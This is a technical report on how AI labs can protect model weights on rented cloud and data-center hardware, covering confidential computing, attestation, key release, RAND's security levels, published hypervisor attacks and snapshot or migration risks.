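# The Irreducible Trusted Computing Base of Operator-Run AI Clusters

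## What a trusted computing base is and who runs the machines

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of things a computer system relies on to stay secure. If one of them fails, or someone malicious controls it, the system's security can fail too. The idea comes from military computing. It now matters to AI companies because many of them train and serve their models on computers that another company owns, houses or administers. In this report, the lab is the AI developer that owns the model, and the operator is the cloud provider, specialist GPU cloud or managed data center that runs the machines for the lab.

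The lab most wants to protect the model's weights on those machines, the numbers that training produced and that determine what the model can do. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to RAND (2024), a US research organization. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model with no restrictions or monitoring. A lab on rented machines therefore needs to know how many people, companies and components could allow such a theft, and how many of them it can stop depending on.

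### Trusted and trustworthy

The US Department of Defense gave the classic definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) in its 1985 criteria for evaluating computer systems, known as the Orange Book. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) quotes it as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", covering hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) puts more emphasis on size, distinguishing the small amount that security depends on from "a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security". Lampson's lecture slides, *Security in Distributed Systems* (2005), rightly add configuration to the list of what a TCB includes, since one wrong rule can let an attacker in even if the firewall itself has no flaws.

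The Orange Book's definition is too narrow for a rented cluster. It covers mechanisms inside the computer and mentions administrators only as people who must enter the right settings. It leaves out a technician with a spare key to the server room and the factory that soldered the board, though the weights could leak through either. A wider definition is more useful here, one that includes everything whose failure or malice could break a stated security property.

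In computer security, trusted components "are those that can hurt you", as Gollmann puts it. He notes that in the 1980s, a component that came with evidence of good behavior was called "trustworthy" instead. A lab trusts the operator's night-shift technician if that technician could copy the weights, even if nobody at the lab knows the technician exists. Background checks and audits may make the technician more trustworthy, but they don't change the size of the TCB. It shrinks only when the technician can no longer reach the weights. Vendors often don't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement in their security claims.

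### Secrecy, integrity and availability

A server's TCB is defined only with respect to a particular property of the server. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) distinguishes three such properties: secrecy (who can read information), integrity (who can change it and how), and availability (how promptly the service responds).

Suppose the lab encrypts its weights, signs the file and puts it on the operator's storage system, but keeps the key somewhere else. The storage system cannot reveal the weights, because it holds only encrypted data. If someone alters the file, the signature check fails and the lab refuses to load it. The storage system can still lose the file, so it remains in the TCB for availability, though not for secrecy or integrity. Lampson and colleagues call this kind of design "fail-secure", meaning that a broken component outside the TCB can wrongly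 deny access but cannot wrongly grant it.

Other components, such as power and cooling, matter almost entirely for availability. A read-only account on an unencrypted backup threatens only secrecy. The reference value the lab uses to check its model file matters for integrity, because someone who replaces it can get the lab to serve a doctored model without having read the original.

The properties also conflict. Lampson and colleagues observe that it is very hard to make a source of information both highly secure and highly available. For example, each extra copy of a decryption key makes an outage less likely but theft more likely. A lab on someone else's premises has little control over availability in any case. A tenant measure is a technical or contractual step that the lab can take or demand without running the facility itself. No such measure stops an operator from switching off the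 power, so the lab can only keep a second copy of the service elsewhere.

### One server, from the building up

In this example, the lab's model has one trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each, so its weights take up about 1 terabyte. That size is realistic, since *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The lab runs the model on one rented server with eight accelerators, which are the GPUs, TPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic. Each accelerator holds an eighth of the weights, about 125 gigabytes, in its own memory. A real cluster has many such servers, but one is enough to show the layers.

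The accelerators need the weights in readable form. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for inference (running a trained model) at this scale. So for as long as the model runs, a terabyte of readable weights sits somewhere inside the server, and whoever can reach it there belongs to the TCB for secrecy. From the bottom up, these are the layers and the parties in control of them when the lab rents an ordinary cloud machine:

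- The building, with its power, cooling, doors and guards, is under the operator's control or that of a landlord who leases it to the operator.
- The operator's technicians install and repair the racks, cables and network switches.
- Chip vendors design the processor and the accelerators, factories make them, a manufacturer assembles the server, and the operator owns the result.
- Chip and server vendors write most of the firmware, the built-in software that starts each chip and board, and the operator decides which version to install.
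- The operator also controls the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server that can power, configure and reflash it remotely.
- The operator runs the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines on the server and shares out its hardware among them.
- The lab administers the operating system inside its virtual machine.
- The lab builds the container, a package holding the program that loads the weights and answers requests, usually with a good deal of other people's open-source code in it.

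The control plane sits alongside this stack. It is the set of interfaces and services through which people and programs create and change machines, storage, identities and keys. The operator runs it, and the lab is one of its users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that operator staff who cannot log in to a customer's machine may still be able to use the control plane to shut it down, copy it or change its configuration, including its security policies.

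The order matters because a lower layer can usually read or alter what runs above it. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts, and altered firmware can subvert the hypervisor. The lab controls only the top two layers, so administering its own software carefully does not secure the six below.

### Four hosting arrangements

The operator's share of the stack depends on what the lab rents. If the lab rents a cloud virtual machine, as in the case just described, the operator supplies the machines, accelerators, networks, storage and key management, and the lab builds its own service on top.

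A leased bare-metal server comes without the operator's hypervisor, and the lab doesn't share the hardware with other customers. The operator still owns the board, normally keeps control of the BMC, and has to clean the server between customers. If a previous customer tampered with the firmware and the cleaning missed it, the next customer gets a server with the tampered firmware.

In colocation, the lab buys its own servers and puts them in someone else's building, typically in a locked cage. The lab controls the firmware and the BMC, while the building's operator supplies space, power, cooling and guards. The lab is also responsible for ensuring that nobody tampers with the hardware in transit.

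A managed model-serving platform gives the operator the most control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples. The operator also runs the serving software and sells access to the model through its own interface, so the lab delivers its weights into a system that another company administers entirely.

| Layer | Cloud virtual machine | Leased bare metal | Colocation | Managed platform |
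|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and guards | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Chip design | Chip vendor | Chip vendor | Chip vendor | Chip vendor |
| Ownership of the server | Operator | Operator | Lab | Operator |
| Choice of firmware, and the BMC | Operator | Mostly operator | Lab | Operator |
| Hypervisor | Operator | None, or the lab's own | None, or the lab's own | Operator |
| Control plane | Operator | Operator | Mostly lab | Operator |
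| Operating system | Lab | Lab | Lab | Operator |
| Container and serving software | Lab | Lab | Lab | Mostly operator |

The table shows the usual case, though contracts vary. The first two rows are the same even under colocation, the arrangement that leaves the lab the most control.

### Hardware that limits the operator

An operator can run a control without gaining access to the weights, because some processors can restrict even their own administrator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that protects code and data even from the system's administrator. The hardware blocks the operating system and hypervisor from accessing the region's memory and disables debugging features that could expose it. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot read it.

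Shielding is of little use if the lab cannot tell a shielded server from an ordinary one that imitates it. To tell them apart, the lab relies on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of which chip, firmware and software are running. The lab, or a key service acting for it, hands over the key that decrypts the weights only if the statement matches what it expects. This step is called key release.

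A root of trust is the first component in a chain of checks, and nothing else checks it. Gollmann quotes the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, which defined roots of trust as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect when they don't. For attestation, the root includes the private key that signs the statements, and anyone who obtains that key can forge them. Gollmann fairly objects that the group's definition shifts from trusted components to trustworthy platforms. A valid attestation shows the lab that known software is running on a known type of chip, but it does not show whether the software or the chip has flaws.

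### Removed, narrowed, moved, remaining

For any layer, a tenant measure can leave the lab's trust in one of four states. The lab is like someone who keeps a diary in a rented flat when the landlord has a spare key.

- If the tenant does nothing, trust in the landlord is remaining: the landlord can come in and read the diary at any time.
- If the landlord agrees to enter only when the tenant is at home, and a door sensor records every entry, trust is narrowed. The tenant now relies on the landlord for less, and a breach would leave a trace.
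- If the tenant has a locksmith change the lock, trust has moved. The landlord's key no longer works, but the locksmith may have kept a copy of the new one.
- If the tenant writes the diary in a good cipher and memorizes the key, trust in the landlord is removed, at least for secrecy. The landlord can walk in, open the diary and learn nothing.

The landlord in the last case can still throw the diary away, so the verdict for availability is "remaining" even where the verdict for secrecy is "removed". People most often mistake "moved" for "removed". A new lock moves trust from the landlord to the locksmith, which is an improvement only if the locksmith is more trustworthy than the landlord.

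### RAND's five security levels

How much trust a lab can afford to leave in place depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

1. SL1 stops amateurs, including untargeted mass attacks.
2. SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals who make a moderate effort.
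3. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
4. SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, of a kind that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year.
5. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The levels measure only secrecy. RAND considered integrity and availability important but out of scope. It also warned that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, because different attacks are often independent paths to the same weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, reports 38 distinct attack vectors in the study.

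Security reviews placed two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below level three, short of the top two levels, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter.

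For storage, SL4 requires the lab to keep weights only in protected setups that are physically separate from everything else, with hardware that caps how much data can leave. As an example, RAND suggests a yearly cap of 5 percent of the weights' size across all connections. For the one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, so a thief who used the entire allowance would need twenty years to take all the weights. RAND adds that a thief might keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model, which cuts the time to ten years. It advises planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

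The cap also limits honest users. Language models produce text in word fragments called tokens, each roughly four bytes long, so 1.6 kilobytes per second allows about 400 tokens per second for the whole protected setup, or about 40 if the lab applies RAND's tenfold discount. Either rate is very low for a server with many simultaneous users. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

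For weights in use, SL4 calls for confidential computing, which means computing inside a TEE, and sets three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attacks, which RAND said accelerator TEEs did not do in 2024. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's responses.

SL4 also bars third parties from any access to the weights or the protected setup. Read literally, that rule is hard to reconcile with renting machines, since the operator's repair technicians are third parties. But RAND suspected that while standard cloud service could not provide the required isolation, "a more boutique service" might. It required any cloud arrangement to give the lab's hardware at least its own room.

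SL5 allows two ways of storing weights. One is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month, with several people approving each transfer. The other is a tamperproof device that holds the weights, performs inference and limited fine-tuning, and has no function for outputting the weights. RAND expected all production use to run on such devices but knew of none in existence. The lab must also build its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. It may not keep any means of recovering a lost key, so if the key is lost, the data is lost for good.

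RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A draft standard for SL5 has since appeared. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

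## How encrypted virtual machines and accelerators exclude the hypervisor

The lab protects its memory from the hypervisor mainly by renting a confidential virtual machine and attaching accelerators that shield their own memory. The hypervisor still allocates processor time, memory and devices, but it handles only encrypted data. Intel calls this protection for server processors Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. NVIDIA added a matching mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200).

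### Memory keys and page ownership

Each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary memory key, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses this key to encrypt the data the machine writes to memory and decrypt it when the machine reads it. The hypervisor never has the key, so if it copies the machine's memory, it gets only ciphertext.

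Encryption alone would not fully protect the virtual machine, because the hypervisor also controls which physical memory page backs each address the machine uses. A malicious hypervisor could restore an old copy of an encrypted page, and the machine would decrypt it and continue with outdated data. It could also swap two pages.

The processor therefore checks who owns each page. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records, for every page of physical memory, which virtual machine owns it and its address within that machine. The processor blocks any write that conflicts with the table, and the virtual machine must accept each page before using it. TDX instead denies the hypervisor access to a confidential machine's address tables, so the hypervisor has to request every change.

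The requests go to the TDX module, a small program that Intel writes and signs. It runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. The module creates confidential machines, ensures that no page has two owners, and hides the processor's registers whenever control returns to the hypervisor. AMD splits this work between the main processor, which enforces the ownership table, and a separate security processor on the same chip, which runs AMD's signed firmware. The firmware manages the keys and records what software each machine started with.

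With either product, the lab relies on a smaller body of vendor software instead of a large body of operator software. This shifts much of its trust for secrecy and integrity from the operator to Intel or AMD. The lab still depends on the operator for availability, because the operator's hypervisor can stop the machine from running.

### Inside a confidential GPU

The GPU needs its own protection because it holds the weights in readable form. The weights also travel to it over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, where someone who controls the server could intercept them.

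NVIDIA has published few details of its design, and most of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the design by reading patents and tracing the traffic between the driver and an H100. When the GPU starts, code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first security controller's firmware. That controller checks the next piece of firmware, and so on. The GPU also records hashes of its firmware and configuration for later attestation (measured boot).

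The GPU then reserves most of its memory as a protected region and turns on a firewall against the rest of the server. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register positions, the control and status fields through which a server manages a GPU. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94 percent with confidential mode off to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 positions do, and the researchers reasonably want it to explain why they remain readable.

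Next, NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, performs a cryptographic handshake with the GPU. The two sides agree on a secret and use it to derive separate keys for each channel between them, 44 keys in all on an H100. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data with a channel key and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it inside the protected region.

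The protection of traffic between GPUs depends on the GPU generation. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted, so someone who could tap those links or the switches between them could read it. NVIDIA says attestation in that mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, which helps against altered switch firmware but not against a tapped link. Blackwell servers with up to eight GPUs encrypt NVLink, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat dates the announcement to the CES trade show in 2026.

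### From power-on to key release

The running example, with 1 terabyte of weights, fits on eight B200s. Each has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory and needs to hold a 125-gigabyte share. Before the server starts, the weights sit encrypted on the operator's storage, and a key service holds the key. The lab can then follow the weights through each step:

1. The server powers on and loads the operator's firmware and hypervisor. Operator staff can copy the encrypted file but cannot read it.
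2. The hypervisor has the TDX module create a confidential virtual machine and load the lab's starting software. The module records a hash of that software. The operator can read the software itself, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting any of the lab's secrets in it. Nobody can read the weights yet.
3. The eight GPUs boot in confidential mode, raise their firewalls and agree on keys with the driver. Their memory contains no weights.
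4. Software in the virtual machine requests a signed report from each GPU. It checks the report's certificates, asks NVIDIA's online service whether any have been revoked, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference list. The driver accepts no work until someone, or the checking software, marks the GPU as ready.
5. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the key service inside its signed attestation statement. The service checks the statement, encrypts the weights key with that public half and sends it back. The hypervisor may relay these messages, but the private half needed to open the reply is in memory it cannot read.
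6. The virtual machine fetches the weights and decrypts them in its own memory. This is the first moment at which readable weights exist on the server. The processor, the TDX module and any program with full privileges inside the virtual machine could now expose them.
7. The driver encrypts each share again for its GPU, which decrypts it in protected memory. From here on, the GPU's hardware and firmware could expose the weights too.

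If everything works as designed, the hypervisor has access only to ciphertext at every step. The security of the weights still depends heavily on who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options, of which the operator's own key service is the most convenient. But someone who takes over the lab's administrator account could edit that service's access policy and decrypt the stored weights without accessing the confidential machine. A compromise of the operator could have the same effect.

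Running the key service on the lab's own machine blocks that route, but the lab has to build the service securely and check attestation statements correctly. The last option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. They add that it is hard to build on some current systems, which lack protected permanent storage.

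### Accelerators with and without their own TEE

NVIDIA's design follows the first of two approaches that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which the accelerator has its own TEE. The weights can reach this accelerator by two routes. A TEE on the main processor can decrypt them and encrypt them again for the accelerator, as in the steps above. Alternatively, the weights can stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, which obtains the key itself. The main processor then only forwards ciphertext and needs no TEE. The lab has less to trust with the second route because it eliminates step 6.

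The other approach uses an accelerator without a TEE and attaches it to an enclave on the main processor. Hardware features in the processor or hypervisor allow only the enclave to use the accelerator. Designers can instead treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. The weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach "is not airtight". If the operator's hypervisor controls access to the accelerator, the approach also defeats its purpose, because the lab must still trust that hypervisor.

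The same distinction applies to other companies' chips, whose capabilities vary, and it also matters who designed them. Google designs its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and both rent them out in their own clouds. A lab that rents a TPU from Google has the same company as chip vendor and operator. A TEE in such a chip could still stop a rogue administrator, but the lab would still have to trust the company. An AMD accelerator in a server with an AMD processor would make one vendor responsible for both halves of the boundary, but that vendor is usually a different company from the operator.

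### The cost on Blackwell

Many labs would not accept this protection if it made their models much slower. The most useful measurements of the slowdown are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai. Their test server closely resembles the running example, with eight B200s and Intel TDX processors. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same hardware and disks.

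| Workload | Model | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Serving, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | About 1%, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 8 | About 3% |
| Training | 41 billion parameters | 8 | 13% |
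| Training | Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% |

The overhead reduces output per second in serving and adds time to each step in training. At 3 percent overhead, a lab would need about 300 more GPUs for every 10,000 to make up the difference.

Most of the large penalty in the first row comes from software. The encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor hands work to the GPU, raising the handoff time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with another model, generating one round of tokens took about 185 handoffs, which added a total of 2.28 milliseconds. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of work once and replaying it as a unit. Protection also forces the processor to wait while each round of tokens is copied back from the GPU. With standard software, the GPU is idle during this wait. The patches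 move the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue.

The overhead of encrypting NVLink is harder to avoid. Encryption takes 10 to 18 percent of the bandwidth between GPUs, so it slows work most when the GPUs exchange a lot of data, as they do constantly in training. In serving, the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the user's prompt, and a longer reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the overhead of protection was 14.4 percent for replies of 256 tokens but only 1.1 percent for replies of 2,048.

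Encryption makes loading much slower, but loading happens only once. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. If all eight GPUs load at once, each would take between 12 and 36 seconds to load its 125-gigabyte share, instead of about 2.4.

Other measurements are much worse. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 and found that protection cut throughput by 63 percent when serving one request at a time and by 35 percent when serving 64. The GPU, model and software all differed from those in the Blackwell tests, so the comparison is loose, but the results resemble Asad and Grunseid's figures for unpatched software. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, Blackwell GPUs with protection enabled reached up to 98 percent of normal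 serving speed. A lab can probably get close to that, but only if it configures its software for the purpose.

These figures all come from single servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time for start-up and attestation. Large training runs use many servers, which normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode does not support this, so the data must pass through the processors at both ends, over the slow encrypted path. The overhead of a large confidential training run could therefore be well above 13 percent.

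A newer standard for connecting devices to confidential machines would remove the detour by letting an approved GPU or network card access the machine's private memory directly. Linux added initial support for parts of the standard in February 2026, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested in June did not yet support it.

### What stays inside the boundary

Even with every protection switched on, the secrecy of the weights depends on:

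- the Intel or AMD processor and its microcode, the low-level code that controls how it executes instructions;
- the TDX module or the firmware of AMD's security processor;
- the GPU and its firmware, along with a separate security chip from Microchip that helps check the firmware on some boards;
- NVIDIA's driver and computing libraries inside the virtual machine;
- the lab's own operating system and serving software.

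The NVIDIA libraries are a particular problem because they are partly closed. Gu and colleagues identified six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Several exposed readable metadata, such as message headers and task progress, and some let an attacker repeat or reorder commands. These leaks did not expose weights, but closed NVIDIA software manages the path that weights travel on. The researchers could observe which keys that software requested but had to infer how it protected the data.

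Asad and Grunseid provide some independent support. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the processor, they counted decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes, which suggests that the software encrypts bulk data in at least that direction. However, this is only a traffic count, and it does not cover transfers from the processor to the GPU, which is the direction used to load the weights.

The lab's own software can also restore the operator's access. Many cloud systems use Kubernetes, a program that deploys and manages containers across servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. If the operator runs Kubernetes for the lab, the operator's staff could read the weights without attacking the hardware.

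EnclaveX releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation check, and it disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the application's memory. Its developers measured no significant slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine itself. A lab could also run Kubernetes itself, replacing the operator's administrators with its own.

Attestation does not catch flaws in the lab's own software. An attacker who compromises the lab's build system could insert code that leaks data before the lab computes the hash that attestation checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which let several parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical results. They also advise including as little outside code as possible.

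### Attacks by malicious hypervisors

A hypervisor that cannot read a machine's memory can still interrupt the machine, move its encrypted pages and observe how it uses the processor. Researchers have repeatedly turned these powers into attacks. Gu and colleagues cite nine software attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX published between 2024 and 2026, including these seven:

| Flaw | Year | What it broke | Fix |
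|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2024 | SEV-SNP: undid a machine's recent memory writes, allowing login without a password | Microcode update |
| WeSee | 2024 | SEV-SNP: sent false interrupts that made the guest system leak keys and grant full access | Linux update |
| Heckler | 2024 | SEV-SNP and TDX: used interrupts to bypass login checks | Linux updates |
| TDXdown | 2024 | TDX: evaded its defense against running a machine one instruction at a time | TDX module update |
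| CounterSEVeillance | 2025 | SEV-SNP: inferred secret keys from the processor's performance counters | Counter protection in newer processors |
| Heracles | 2025 | SEV-SNP: guessed memory contents by moving pages and comparing ciphertext | Firmware option to forbid moving pages |
| RMPocalypse | 2025 | SEV-SNP: corrupted the page-ownership table during start-up, allowing forged attestation | Firmware update |

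The other two, TDXploit (2025) and TELESCOPE (2026), target TDX and rely on similar observation of caches, timing and performance counters.

An attacker at the operator needs to steal only the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long, because the operator already stores the encrypted weights. Several of these attacks could therefore be enough, even though they extract far too little data to copy a terabyte of weights. The lab can reduce this risk by erasing the key from the virtual machine as soon as the weights have loaded, though the key is still exposed while they load.

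The fixes also depend on the operator, which usually installs firmware and microcode on rented machines. The lab can refuse to release its key to a server whose attestation shows an outdated version, but this doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet, and new ones have appeared every year. The hypervisor is therefore best classed as "narrowed" for secrecy and integrity, with much of the remaining trust moved to the chip vendors. A malicious hypervisor can no longer copy the weights directly, but an attacker who knows of an unpublished flaw might still be able to steal them.

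### The draft SL5 requirements

The draft standard for RAND's highest level would shrink the boundary further. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published it as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It requires accelerators to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. An accelerator that handles the weights must:

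- have its own identity key, embedded during manufacturing, and a key store that the server cannot access;
- control access to its own memory, with no way for the server to override it;
- cut off the server's access before decrypting anything, and encrypt its output before restoring access;
- encrypt its traffic with other accelerators;
- run only signed code, including the small programs that perform individual mathematical operations;
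- resist physical tampering wherever it holds readable data.

According to the draft, Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the main processor. The draft is right because, as the steps above show, the virtual machine configures the GPU, holds the session keys, and handles the readable weights. The firewall inside the GPU therefore doesn't help if an attacker breaks TDX or SEV-SNP. The draft also notes that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, a serious omission for machines in someone else's building.

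Even if the accelerator runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the server could combine approved operations in a harmful order, for example by having one operation copy part of the weights into the area reserved for the model's output. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such composition attacks. Labs could restrict the accelerator to a few large programs that they have each checked as a whole, or the accelerator could check the order of operations. The draft urges labs to press chip vendors for the missing features now, since they take years to develop.

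### Ascend-CC, a design without the main processor

The draft's example of a more promising design is Ascend-CC, which researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich built by modifying the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024, *ASCEND-CC*). The weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, so the hypervisor, operating system and main processor are all outside the TCB for secrecy.

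The lab agrees on a key directly with the accelerator. It uses that key to encrypt the weights and the programs for the model's operations, and computes a code that authenticates the order of those programs. The server copies the encrypted package into the accelerator's memory and gives the command to run the model. The accelerator then removes the server's access to that memory. It checks the order of operations and decrypts the weights only after confirming that the access is gone. If the server interrupts the process, the confirmation never arrives and the weights stay encrypted.

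When the model finishes, the accelerator encrypts the result with the user's key and gives the server access only to the encrypted result. The check on the order of operations prevents the server from inserting a command to copy out the weights.

The slowdown was small for realistic models. Inference took 0.028 percent longer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. The largest slowdown was 16 percent, for a 125-million-parameter model with a 50-token prompt, because encryption took up a much larger share of that very short computation.

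These results don't yet show that the design would work for a frontier model. Dhar and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on an accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory. The weights in the running example would fill 32 such accelerators, leaving almost no memory for the computation. Their threat model also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. A lab could not add the design to rented accelerators itself, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The lab would have to persuade the manufacturer to build the design, and then trust the manufacturer's chip and firmware with the unencrypted weights.

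## Copying, saving and moving a running model

An ordinary hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory, save the whole machine to disk, or move it to another server while it runs. Each of these functions could give the operator a copy of the model. Operators routinely use them for security monitoring, maintenance and balancing load between servers, so a dishonest employee might not need to install anything unusual.

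### Reading, saving and moving

Reading guest memory means copying bytes out of a virtual machine while it runs. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer, 2025) explains that the hypervisor can inspect all of a virtual machine's memory, its processor registers and the state of its attached devices. Software inside the virtual machine cannot inspect the hypervisor, so the lab may never find out that the memory was copied.

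The hypervisor reads memory as raw bytes without labels, which makes the contents hard to interpret but is only a small obstacle to finding a key. Fellicious and colleagues describe an earlier tool, SSHKex, that extracts the session keys of OpenSSH, a common remote-login program, from a virtual machine's memory. It pauses the machine only twice per session and adds about 50 milliseconds to the connection time on average. Another method uses a trained classifier to find OpenSSH keys and takes about 0.4 seconds to search one program's memory.

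A snapshot records the complete state of a virtual machine at one moment, including its memory, registers and device state. The hypervisor saves the snapshot as a file and can restart the machine from it later. Suspending a machine saves the same kind of state but also stops the machine until someone resumes it. The file can outlast the machine, so anyone who can read the operator's storage or backups becomes part of the TCB for secrecy.

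Live migration sends the machine's state over the network to a second server. The machine keeps running on the first server for most of the transfer, pauses briefly, and continues on the second. According to Intel's 2025 migration specification, the pause is typically too short to break network connections. The lab might not notice the move, even though the lab now depends on whoever controls the second server.

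### Which functions reach the GPU

In the running example, the weights are in GPU memory, so the way the operator attaches the GPUs matters. With passthrough, the hypervisor gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, whose own driver controls it. With NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, NVIDIA software in the hypervisor manages the card and can divide it among several virtual machines.

| Hypervisor function | Passthrough GPU | NVIDIA virtual GPU |
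|---|---|---|
| Reading guest memory | Reaches the decryption key, and the weights while they load, but not GPU memory | The same, but the operator's software also manages the card |
| Snapshot or suspension | Can save system memory, but has no standard way to save GPU memory | Saves the whole machine, including the GPU's state |
| Live migration | Not supported | Moves the whole machine, including the GPU's state |

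The virtual GPU column follows two pages of NVIDIA's product documentation, *Suspend-Resume* and *Live Migration*. The source and destination hardware must match closely. For example, NVIDIA does not support moving a machine from an H100 to an H200. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration with passthrough.

Migration is fast where it works. A link that carries 400 gigabits per second could transfer all the weights, about one terabyte, in about 20 seconds. Under RAND's example of a data cap for SL4, the same transfer would take 20 years. Weights are also unusually easy to migrate during serving, because the hypervisor has to resend any memory that changes during the transfer, and serving never changes the weights, whereas training changes them at every step.

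Passthrough stops the hypervisor's standard tools from copying GPU memory, but it doesn't protect the weights from a malicious operator. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read the decryption key from system memory and use it to decrypt the weights file in the operator's storage. The operator may also be able to read GPU memory directly. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack called TunnelS, which uses a modified NVIDIA driver to copy GPU memory over the server's PCIe connection when it is otherwise idle. The model keeps running normally during the attack.

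### What it takes to move an encrypted machine

The source and destination hypervisors can migrate an ordinary virtual machine by themselves because they can read its memory. They can't do this with a confidential virtual machine, because its memory key never leaves the source processor.

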